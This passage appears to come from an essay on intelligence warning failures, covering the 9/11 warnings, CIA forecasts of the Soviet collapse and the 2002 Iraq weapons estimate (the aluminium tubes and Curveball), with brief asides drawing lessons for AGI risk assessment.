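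Over the next two years the agencies learned that bin Laden ran his own organization, with its own targets and commanders, and that it had been involved in attacks on Americans in Yemen and Somalia. The 1997 update left this out. Its six pages mentioned bin Laden in three sentences, once as a "terrorist financier", and did not mention al Qaeda. An intelligence official quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *CIA warned of attacks in 1995* defended the update, saying it had identified bin Laden's threats and said they might portend attacks in the United States. Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director, replied that the warning was two sentences long and contained no strategic analysis. He seems to have undercounted by one sentence, but he was right that the analysis was missing. The agencies completed no further estimate on terrorism before September 11.

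Between January 20 and September 10, 2001, the President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden. John McLaughlin told the 9/11 Commission that the total output of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center (CTC) "dramatically eclipsed" anything a new intelligence estimate could have contained, though he conceded that most of its analysts' work dealt with collection. In all this material the Commission found no complete account of bin Laden's strategy and no authoritative judgment of how large a threat he posed. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, recognized the lack of strategic analysis in late 2000. The CTC set up a branch for it in July 2001 but struggled to find about ten analysts to staff it, and the branch's new chief started work on September 10.

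Senior officials disagreed about how dangerous al Qaeda was. Clarke raised the question in his first memo to Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, in January 2001, and again in a note to her on September 4. In the note he described two schools of thought. One implicitly treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every eighteen to twenty-four months, in which case existing policy might be proportionate. The other saw it as the "point of the spear of radical Islam".

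The record favoured the first school. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. A few months before the attacks, the man who had headed the CTC's analysis until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "grand" terrorism, since most terrorism was neither. He was right about most attacks, but one very large attack can do more harm than all the ordinary ones together. At the rate in Clarke's note, al Qaeda would have needed more than two centuries to kill as many people as died on September 11.

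Clarke asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack that killed "hundreds" of Americans, and the 9/11 Commission pointed out that he did not write "thousands". Even the most worried official therefore underestimated the attack, perhaps by a factor of ten. But this underestimate does little to explain why the government did not do more, since Clarke already thought the prospect of hundreds of deaths was reason enough to act.

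An estimate was the usual way to bring a disagreement like this into the open, because members of Congress and senior officials outside the small counterterrorism circle would have noticed it. Nobody asked for one, probably in part because McLaughlin believed the daily output was better than an estimate. Secrecy also kept the argument among a few people. Papers about al Qaeda reached the military's Joint Staff in a red package that many generals and admirals were not cleared to open.

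An estimate might not have settled the matter. The agencies could have negotiated a compromise between the two views or repeated what they had written in 1997. But if the estimate had recorded a dissent, the president and Congress would have learned that experts disagreed about the size of the threat, which was hard to see from forty separate articles in the Daily Brief.

### The August 2001 briefing

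A simpler reading of the record is that the agencies warned the White House, which failed to act. People who take this view usually cite the President's Daily Brief of August 6, 2001, which contained an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". OODA Loop (2004) reported that Bush and his top advisers had by then seen a stream of alarming reports, with headlines such as "Bin Laden planning multiple operations". The CIA wrote the August article because Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to tell him that the danger was current and serious.

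According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the article did not lead to any National Security Council meeting about a possible attack in the United States. Bush told the Commission that the article was historical. He also remembered being heartened that the FBI had 70 investigations under way.

Bush had a point, because most of the article was about events between 1997 and 1999. The analysts named no date and did not suggest that terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. They mentioned one specific hijacking plot, intended to free prisoners, and said they could not corroborate it. But they also reported recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings", and a call in May about a group planning attacks inside the country. The White House released the text in April 2004 with a fact sheet giving its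 own interpretation (USINFO, *White House Releases Text of Declassified Intelligence Briefing*, 2004). A commentary reproduced in Saylor Academy's *Memo Example* contrasted the text with what White House officials had said about it over the previous two years.

The figure of 70 investigations shows how a warning can reassure its reader. The CIA had repeated the number from the FBI, and the 9/11 Commission found that nobody had checked its basis.

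The government also acted that summer, mostly overseas. The military put its troops in six countries on the highest alert and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and operations against cells linked to al Qaeda involved 20 countries. Bush's earlier briefings had discussed general threats to attack America, but the specific threats in them were all overseas.

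The US government did much less at home than abroad. On July 2 the FBI told police forces that it had no information about a credible threat of attack in the United States but could not rule one out. Later that month its acting director told his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack, but he did not tell them to look for plots.

The same agencies had done better in December 1999. That month Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to bomb Los Angeles airport. The arrests were on the television news, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies passed information to police departments and airport managers who had rarely seen any. The 9/11 Commission thought this information mattered at least as much as people's existing nervousness about computer failures at the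 turn of the millennium. Officials were acting on concrete evidence of a plot rather than on greater imagination, which fits Dahl's finding that precise warnings are the ones that lead to action. Moussaoui's arrest in August 2001 might have had a similar effect if anyone had understood what it meant.

### Did the remedy fit the diagnosis?

The Commission's main proposal was a Director of National Intelligence with authority over all the agencies, which was an odd remedy if the most important failure was one of imagination. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Long and Rovner, 2005) is among the critiques of the Commission's approach to intelligence reform.

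A stronger director could plausibly help with the management failures. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior officials, "We are at war", and asked them to spare no resources against al Qaeda. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo was meant for the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. But control over budgets and staff does not make anyone work out how terrorists might use an airliner. The CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform*, a participant's account of the 2004 reform, says the basic questions were how much central managerial authority the agencies needed and where in the government to put it.

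Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in a book summarized by the Hoover Institution that the Commission's analysis was superficial, neglected the scholarship on surprise attacks, and exaggerated the benefits of central control. *Intelligence Reform Opportunity Lost* describes the rhetoric around the new post as a triumph of domestic over international politics.

The Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" imagination, an aim often called institutionalizing it. Analysts would be required to carry out something like the four steps, so that a warning would not depend on which novels one official had read. This is more practical than it sounds, but someone would still have to decide which of many imagined attacks deserved analysts' time, and the routine could easily become a matter of filling in forms. Testimony to Congress, published by Brookings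 as *The 9/11 Commission Report*, accepted the need for more imagination but argued that good intelligence also depends on common sense, routine police work and a sensible allocation of resources.

Ten years later, in *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States* (Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues, 2014), the former commissioners asked whether the government had institutionalized imagination, but gave no clear answer. They worried about public complacency and cyberattacks, and quoted a former agency head who thought the country's readiness for cyberattacks was at "September 10th levels."

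### What "failure of imagination" can mean

People had thought of suicide hijackings before September 11, so "failure of imagination" is wrong if it means, as it often does, that nobody had thought of the attack. The phrase is fair if it means that the agencies failed to work the possibility through, which can be checked against documents. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center (CTC) wrote no analysis of aircraft as weapons, listed no signs of such a plot and asked nobody to look for them. The CTC's workload and its focus on collecting intelligence help explain these omissions, and ambiguous evidence does not. This gives some support to Zegart's institutional explanation.

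The claim that leaders did not grasp the scale of the danger is harder to test. Clinton, Bush and their advisers all said they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous. The 9/11 Commission doubted that they fully understood, "given the character and pace of their policy efforts". But if we infer a lack of imagination from how little leaders did, we can't then use it to explain why they did so little. A president who fully understood the danger, but thought that neither Congress nor the public would support a war in Afghanistan, might have done just as little.

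With AGI, too, many people have already published accounts of how things could go wrong, so a published scenario is weak evidence that a government is prepared for it. It would be more useful to know whether any agency has worked out the early signs of one of these scenarios and told someone to watch for them.

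## The Soviet collapse: what the CIA forecast and what it missed

The Soviet Union was the main subject of American intelligence for more than forty years, until it officially ceased to exist on December 31, 1991. The best-known critic of the CIA's record on it was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York. Before the collapse, Moynihan (1991) wrote in *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?* that the agency had been "repeatedly wrong" for a quarter of a century about the main political and economic questions it had to answer. According to *A Critic at Large Spooked*, a New Yorker article, he later called the agency's failure to foresee the collapse its "defining failure". In January 1995 he introduced a bill to close the agency, the *Abolition of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1995*.

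Moynihan's main source was Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA from 1977 to 1981. Turner wrote in a 1991 article that the agency's official view of the Soviet crisis had "missed by a mile". Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, found that Moynihan cited this article in a confirmation hearing, a book, a television interview and a Harvard commencement address, but could not find him quoting an intelligence paper.

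The chief defenders were not neutral either. Douglas MacEachin ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989, so his monograph *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, which the agency published in 1996, defended work he had largely supervised. Bruce Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, but he did his original research with Jeffrey Richelson, an outside scholar who had obtained the papers through freedom of information requests.

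The agencies had three things to forecast in the Soviet collapse: a long economic decline, a political crisis, and the breakup of the country, including its timing. But Moynihan treated the collapse as a single event that they either saw coming or did not.

### The economic decline

The CIA's best forecasts were about the economy. In July 1977 its economists wrote that the Soviet economy faced "serious strains in the decade ahead". For twenty-five years the country had grown by putting ever more labour and capital into production, which made up for using both inefficiently. The CIA thought this could not go on for another ten years.

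The CIA's directors repeated the forecast publicly every year before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In June 1979 Turner testified that a continued fall in the growth rate was "inevitable through most of the 1980s". In September 1980 he said that the economy might look "so dismal by the mid-1980s" that the leadership would turn to more liberal policies, possibly including structural reform. Mikhail Gorbachev adopted roughly these policies after he came to power in 1985.

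This testimony is hard to reconcile with Turner's 1991 article, in which he said he had never heard anyone at the CIA suggest that many Soviets saw a systemic economic problem. According to MacEachin, CIA officials said at all four of Turner's annual hearings that the Soviet leadership had noticed the problem. Turner may have meant that the agency never grasped how badly broken the system was, in which case the testimony does not contradict his article.

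In mid-1991 the House intelligence committee asked outside economists to review the CIA's work on the Soviet economy. MacEachin quotes their November report, in which they called most of the CIA's reports up to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". They found it hard to believe that anyone could read the annual public reports and think the Soviet economy was booming. They also criticized some of the CIA's measurements. Their review is the most independent evidence in the dispute, but it covers only economics.

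Correctly forecasting slower growth is also different from forecasting collapse. In *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, a 1999 collection of estimates he edited, CIA historian Benjamin Fischer quotes a former Soviet economist who pointed out that many countries have weak economies but few political systems collapse in peacetime. When Gorbachev took office, most observers expected the Soviet economy to muddle through for another decade or two. Fischer writes that most experts now think Gorbachev's reforms brought down the economy, rather than the economy bringing down the reforms. If they are right, the CIA could have measured the economic decline perfectly and still not known that the state was about to fall.

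### How large was the Soviet economy?

The CIA put Soviet growth in the early 1980s at slightly under 2% a year. Anders Åslund, an economist, objected that a country growing at that rate would have had little need for reform. Herbert Meyer, a former Fortune editor who had worked for the CIA's director, thought an economy could not grow like that while food shortages got worse. MacEachin replied that gross national product (GNP) counts everything a country produces, including weapons and goods that nobody buys, so it can rise while living standards stagnate.

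He was right about GNP, but the 2% growth figure was probably still wrong. Berkowitz accepts that actual growth was essentially zero. Five years of 2% growth would have made the economy about 10% larger, so the error was too small to hide the decline from anyone who read the rest of the report.

The comparison with the United States was more misleading. In March 1989 the CIA wrote that the Soviet economy had grown from about a third of the size of the American one in 1950 to almost 60% in 1975, before slipping back. To get such figures, analysts valued both countries' output first in dollars and then in rubles, and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. The Soviet economy looks larger in dollars than in rubles, because dollar prices put a high value on goods that were relatively cheap to produce in the Soviet Union and expensive in America.

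The two results differed by more than 25 percentage points. If, for illustration, the ruble comparison gave 48% and the dollar comparison 74%, the mean would be:

√(0.48 × 0.74) ≈ 0.60

The outside economists criticized the CIA because a reader who saw only "60%" could not tell how uncertain the estimate was. MacEachin says the agency's main comparison papers gave both figures, but concedes that many readers never noticed the caveats. He also concedes that the agency almost certainly did not allow fully for the poor quality of Soviet goods, which would make the true ratio lower.

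MacEachin doubts that the CIA's message would have changed if it had put the Soviet economy at "about 50 percent" or "two-fifths" of the size of America's, instead of three-fifths. It might have, because the same military spending is a heavier burden on a smaller economy. In 1988 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought defence took 15–17% of Soviet GNP. If the economy was really two-fifths the size of America's, and all of the error was in civilian output, then by rough arithmetic the same military spending would have taken about 24%. A government in that position would have far less scope to spend money on placating an unhappy public.

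The CIA's most embarrassing estimate was for Germany. Its *World Factbook* for 1987 put output per head $100 lower in West Germany than in East Germany, because two analysts had converted their figures into dollars by different methods. Another CIA handbook that year put West Germany 32% ahead, which still placed East German output per head at about three-quarters of the West German level.

### From decline to political crisis

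In August 1979 CIA analysts wrote that discontented consumers would cause the regime "serious economic and political problems" in the 1980s, but probably wouldn't pose a real threat to the state in the short run. In a 1983 paper, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) counted more than 280 strikes, demonstrations and outbreaks of violence since 1970. So the agencies knew people were unhappy, but not whether this would ever endanger the government.

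The agencies gave an answer in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of November 1985, *Domestic Stresses on the Soviet System*. Of the two defenders, MacEachin quotes a sentence in which the agencies did "not exclude the possibility" of a serious threat to the regime "at some unforeseeable future time". Berkowitz includes a much plainer judgment, that over the next five years and for the foreseeable future the country's troubles would "not present a challenge to the system of political control".

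In 1985 the agencies ruled out a challenge to the Soviet regime's control for the next five years, and that forecast failed in under three and a half. By April 1989 CIA analysts were writing that the country was "less stable today than at any time since Stalin's great purge" and that nationalist movements could tear the system apart. Berkowitz notes that the collapse came just after the five years ended, but the agencies had ruled out even a challenge to the regime's control, which is much less than a collapse. The CIA can't blame the error on joint drafting, because in April 1986 its own analysts wrote that the regime would be able to contain social tensions for the foreseeable future.

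The forecast was more reasonable than it looks now, since Gorbachev had not yet allowed the open debate and contested elections that gave his opponents a chance to challenge him. The CIA did see his dilemma early. In the same 1986 paper, its analysts expected powerful officials to resist his changes and doubted that he could introduce reforms large enough to stop the decline. In September 1988 they saw a "good chance" that his rivals would move against him or that he would move against them first. A few days later he reorganized the party and retired several of his opponents.

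In testimony to Congress late in 1988, quoted by Fischer, MacEachin gave a much less flattering account of his office's work. He said the CIA had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for transformation might be building. If such a study had existed, he said, "we never would have been able to publish it", and people would have been calling for his head. This was too harsh on his analysts, who had written several papers on political pressures. But his testimony is good evidence that they knew which conclusions their readers would not tolerate, and it supports the institutional explanation of intelligence failure.

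From 1988 on, the CIA expected change sooner than the intelligence agencies did in their joint estimates. In June 1988 its Soviet office saw a "good chance" that Gorbachev would cut his armed forces unilaterally by the end of the decade. In November the agencies jointly wrote that Moscow would prefer mutual reductions and that an acceptable agreement "could take years". The next month Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops at the United Nations.

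The CIA and most of the other agencies disagreed most in 1989. In September, the CIA's Soviet office predicted worsening instability and saw ethnic violence and secession as the greatest danger. Two months later, most of the agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that the turmoil would be manageable without repression severe enough to derail reform. John Helgerson, who headed the CIA's analysts, dissented. He saw "a significant chance" that within two years Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events", which is what happened.

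### The breakup and its timing

The papers that Fischer and MacEachin reproduce show how the judgments changed as the end approached.

| Date | Who wrote it | Main judgment |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | All agencies (NIE) | The old communist order is "in its death throes". Over the next year, further deterioration short of anarchy is most likely. |
| April 1991 | CIA, "The Soviet Cauldron" | Economic crisis, independence movements and anti-communists are "breaking down the Soviet empire". Military and security chiefs are preparing to use force, but a dictatorship would probably not last. |
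| May 1991 | CIA, "Gorbachev's Future" | Within a year "a major shift of power to the republics" will have taken place, unless a coup blocks it. |
| July 1991 | All agencies (NIE) | Four possible futures over five years. The likeliest are a looser, voluntary union and a violent fragmentation. |
| September 1991 | All agencies (special NIE) | After a failed coup, a loose association of republics is most likely over the next year and disintegration least likely. |

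The two CIA papers from the spring of 1991 were the best of these. According to Berkowitz and Richelson's 1995 article, *The CIA Vindicated*, "The Soviet Cauldron" supported its warning of a coup with facts that a sceptical reader would have to explain away. Hardliners were talking in public about using the army to restore order, officers sympathetic to democracy had lost important posts, and the security forces had shown they could move many troops into Moscow at short notice. Hardliners attempted a coup that August, but it failed within days, and power passed to the republics.

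The joint estimates were less useful. In July the agencies assigned no probabilities to their four futures, and the two they thought most likely were close to opposites, so a president could not have planned for both. In September, three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, they ranked disintegration last. Their disintegration scenario included republics fighting for control of nuclear weapons, which did not happen, and most of the republics did form a loose Commonwealth of Independent States. But Fischer, who is generally sympathetic, concludes that the analysts did not foresee fifteen new countries. He thinks they probably gave too much weight to the economy and too little to nationalism, which the CIA's Soviet office had been warning about for two years.

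MacEachin concedes that the CIA did not forecast the breakup as inevitable, "either in timing or form". He argues that nobody could have, because it depended on accidents and personal decisions. Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, might have lived longer. Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party boss, might have succeeded him instead of Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin might have lost the Russian election that put him in a position to resist the coup. MacEachin says the CIA did report that conditions had made it inevitable that "something would happen". His argument about timing is persuasive, but that forecast was too vague to be wrong.

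Timur Kuran, an economist, offered a more general reason why nobody could have set a date. In "Now Out of Never", a 1991 article on the East European revolutions of 1989, he argued that people living under a repressive government hide what they really think. Each person will protest only once enough others are doing so. Imagine ten citizens, and list how many people each would need to see protesting before joining in:

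0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first citizen protests alone. Nobody joins, because the next two each need to see two protesters. Suppose one of those two becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one protester. That person joins, which makes two protesters and brings in the third citizen, who brings in the fourth, and so on until all ten are in the street. An observer could not have told the two situations apart beforehand, because in both, nine people were keeping quiet. The citizens themselves may not have known how many protesters they needed to see before joining.

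Kuran's argument fits Eastern Europe in 1989 better than the Soviet Union in 1991. By 1991 Soviet citizens had voted in contested elections and openly joined nationalist movements, so many of their preferences were no longer hidden. Analysts still could not know whether soldiers and officials would obey the leaders of a coup, and much depended on that during the August coup attempt. The argument is a good excuse for not having dated the collapse years ahead, but a poor one for the estimate of September 1991, because most of the republics had declared independence by then.

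### Why senior officials felt unwarned

Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, told Berkowitz and Richelson that he remembered no warnings precise enough to act on, and that if there had been any, they were "lost in the fog" of everything else he had to read. Robert Gates, his deputy and later director of the CIA, remembered it differently. In the summer of 1990 he had sent Bush a memo about the CIA's warnings, and a secret group under Condoleezza Rice, then on Scowcroft's staff, had been planning for a Soviet collapse. Rice knew that the agencies disagreed, but officials who dealt with the analysts less often did not know that the CIA was unusually pessimistic.

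Gates and Bush later disagreed about whether the CIA had warned them of the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev. On August 17, Gates handed Bush the President's Daily Brief, in which CIA analysts wrote that the danger was growing "that hardliners will precipitate large-scale violence". Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on August 20 giving more power to the republics, so his opponents had a deadline. The plotters struck the day after the brief. In their memoirs, which Berkowitz compares, Gates considered the brief a warning, while Bush wrote that they had had "no specific information on what might happen or when". Only someone inside the plot could have supplied that information, and even Gorbachev did not have it. Bush's reaction fits Dahl's finding that leaders act on precise warnings and tend not to act on general ones.

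The earlier warnings had arrived gradually, so they were easy to absorb without changing anything. An official who read every report would have found each one only a little worse than the last, and none that required a decision. Turner called the Soviet economic outlook "bleak" in 1980, and in 1988, when the danger was much greater, MacEachin used the same word for the prospects of Gorbachev's programme.

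Bush also had reasons to stay with Gorbachev however poor his prospects were. Gorbachev had accepted German reunification and was signing arms agreements, and officials wanted as many agreements as possible while he was still in power. They distrusted Yeltsin, and they feared that undermining Gorbachev would lead to a successful coup by hardliners. Berkowitz and Richelson conclude that if anyone failed, it was the policymakers, not the agencies. A clearer warning would probably not have changed American policy much, though it might have made officials less surprised.

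MacEachin conceded that if so many former officials were wrong about what the CIA had told them, communication between the agency and its readers had "at best, been poor". Outsiders had even less to go on, because the most important papers remained secret for several years after the collapse, and Turner's article became the standard account partly because nobody could check it.

### How much of Moynihan's charge survives

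The defenders' connections to the CIA would matter more if the dispute rested on memories, but anyone can now read the main documents. Still, MacEachin chose which passages to print, and the CIA paid for the Harvard case study that first brought many of the papers to attention. Berkowitz also mislabels a source in a way that favors the agencies. He writes that by the spring of 1989 they were telling leaders the situation was essentially irretrievable, and quotes "the 1989 NIE" as evidence, but his own endnote shows that the quotation comes from a CIA paper. The actual 1989 NIE was the optimistic one from which Helgerson dissented.

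The US ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, who read the intelligence regularly, wrote in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that the agencies had worked "much better than many assumed" but were "not always right". That seems fair. Moynihan was wrong to say that they missed the collapse completely, and wrong about the economy except on its size. His criticism is strongest for 1985 and 1986, when the CIA and the other agencies all thought the regime's control was safe for the foreseeable future. Kent's board had made a similar mistake about Cuba in 1962, when it expected Soviet leaders to behave as they had before.

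President Bush would have had a better picture of the Soviet Union if he had relied on the CIA's own papers instead of the joint estimates of November 1989 and September 1991. Relying on the CIA's papers alone in 1986 would not have helped President Reagan.

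## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate: groupthink or a reasonable inference?

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, and its investigators found that the agencies had been wrong about all three.

Two official inquiries examined the error. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed "group think", among other failings, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Its members, from both parties, approved the findings unanimously, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004). The Silberman-Robb commission, the presidential commission that wrote the *Case Study*, blamed poor collection and careless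 analysis. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote about misperception in 1968, thought both inquiries had missed that the agencies' suspicion was the most plausible reading of Iraq's behaviour. He argued that their real error was to be so certain.

The disagreement matters for any threat without precedent. If groupthink caused the error, outsiders free of the group's pressure would probably have avoided it, but if the agencies drew a natural inference from thin evidence, most outsiders would have drawn it too.

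### What the agencies claimed

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team the United States sent to look for the weapons, compared the estimate's claims with what was in the country.

| Subject | October 2002 estimate | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its programme and will probably have a weapon this decade, though probably not before 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
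| Biological | Iraq has biological weapons and makes germs in mobile plants; most of the programme is larger than before the 1991 Gulf War (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons soon after the war; no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq has chemical weapons (high confidence), probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
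| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | Correct |

The agencies judged Saddam Hussein's intentions more accurately than his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had never given up his intention to make chemical weapons again once UN sanctions ended.

Several senators had asked for the estimate because they expected to vote on a resolution about Iraq. The officer in charge had his instructions by the morning of September 12. He sent out a draft on September 23, met the agencies' analysts for one day on September 25, and had an approved estimate in print on October 1. Officers who manage estimates told the Senate committee that they would ideally have about three months. To save time, the drafters took much of the text from earlier papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council (NIC) thought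 any outsiders would have been "an amen chorus", so he did not consider skipping their review a great loss.

The rush caused at least one visible mistake, when the State Department's objection to reports about African uranium ended up in the section on aluminium tubes. But the rush does not explain the main errors, because the agencies had been arguing about the tubes for almost a year and a half and had relied on their main source on biological weapons for more than two years.

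The public had to wait much longer to judge the estimate. The CIA published an unclassified version in October 2002, and the White House released an extract of the secret text in July 2003. The CIA released its own declassified copy in June 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment changed most. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear programme. In October 2002 they wrote that it had begun restarting it soon after UN inspectors left in December 1998. They had no direct evidence that Saddam had decided to do this, but they did have a new piece of physical evidence.

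A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor, which must be extremely strong. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a hard aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose.

In April 2001 CIA analysts wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day the Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. A month later they found a better explanation, that Iraq used tubes like these to make 81 mm artillery rockets. Iraq had 160,000 such tubes in 1989 and declared the remaining 66,737 to international inspectors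 in 1996.

The CIA replied that the tubes matched a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The inner diameter was close, but the walls were more than three times as thick as in any of Zippe's designs, and the tubes were more than twice as long. The CIA also thought the tubes were too precisely specified and too expensive to be for rockets. But the Department of Energy found the specifications two to five times too loose for a rotor. Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, while an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a less precise one.

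The quantity was also odd for a centrifuge program. By the commission's figures, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country developing nuclear weapons in secret had run that many centrifuges. The order was fairly ordinary for rockets, since Iraq had once kept 160,000 rocket tubes in stock.

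The rocket explanation lost partly because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. CIA analysts became more confident because the Army's experts agreed with them. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket and said they had never received the Department of Energy's report. They should also have known that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries made rockets from the same alloy.

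The CIA also passed up chances to find its mistake. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and in 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in early September, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Later that month it gave outside contractors a stack of its own material on the tubes, and the next day they returned a report supporting its view. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA wrote at least nine more papers on Iraq's attempts to buy tubes, but sent most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not challenge them. Tenet, the CIA's director, told the senators that he had not heard of the dispute until mid-September 2002.

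All the agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes to serve as rotors. Many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to do so. But it was weak evidence, because the tubes fit a rocket exactly.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called that a cover story and counted it as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was lying or telling the truth, so the statement should have barely changed their estimate. The commission wrote in its *Case Study* that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

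Even the dissenters suspected Iraq of pursuing nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy rejected the centrifuge reading but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about African uranium that turned out to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall judgment. Its analysts believed Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. They thought Iraq "may be" pursuing a full programme, but considered the evidence for one "inadequate".

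The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets. It found that the strict specifications came mainly from engineers who feared their superiors and were under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets quickly. The tubes are the hardest part of the agencies' record to defend on the grounds that the evidence was ambiguous. As the commission noted, analysts had to answer a technical question, which didn't require them to predict anything or read Saddam's mind. They already had most of the facts or could have got them.

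### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The agencies relied mainly on one man for their judgment about biological weapons, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, and the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agencies had judged before his reports that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in 2002 they wrote that it "has" them.

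A foreign intelligence service controlled access to the source code-named Curveball. It questioned him itself and told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. It passed his information to the DIA's human intelligence service, whose officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge his honesty. The analysts could check only whether his story was technically plausible, which it was. In the estimate they called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

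Doubts about him began early and continued until the war:

- In May 2000 an American official on loan to the CIA met him once. The foreign service had said he spoke no English, but he spoke it very well, and he seemed to have a bad hangover.
- In early 2001 the foreign service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.
- Also in 2001, two foreign services noted that a wall blocked the path along which he said the mobile laboratories drove. CIA analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites.
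- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make up intelligence.
- In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other good sources.
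- In December 2002 an operations officer argued at a heated CIA meeting that nobody should rely on him. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst who knew the case best, and that analyst believed him.

The CIA did not share its operational messages about Curveball with analysts at other agencies, and the estimate did not mention the problems with him as a source. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but nobody told them about the warnings. The division chief remembered raising the matter with Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech, but both said he had not. The commission could not settle exactly who had said what, but it found that the criticism became milder when officials wrote it down and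 as it moved up the hierarchy.

The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records showed he had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed twelve people. The agency withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had invented them to get asylum.

### When many reports count as one

A hundred reports look like a lot of evidence, but it matters how many people they come from. Suppose the odds that the laboratories exist are even, or 1 to 1. Suppose also that each report is three times as probable if they exist as if they don't. Five reports from five independent witnesses would then give:

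1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds are now 243 to 1, or a probability of about 99.6%. If all five reports come from one witness who would repeat his story whether or not it was true, only the first counts, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A report from a second, independent witness would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, but more reports from the first witness would not change them.

The agencies thought they had three other witnesses, each of whom supplied one report on mobile facilities, but all three proved problematic. One had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war. The agencies attributed the claim in the estimate to "multiple sensitive sources",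 so readers could not tell that almost all of the reporting came from Curveball.

Defenders of the estimate point out that other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had banned weapons. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because at least one of them was also receiving Curveball's reports. An estimate of AGI risk could go wrong in the same way if several agencies cited different experts who all relied on the same company's account of its systems.

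### Layering

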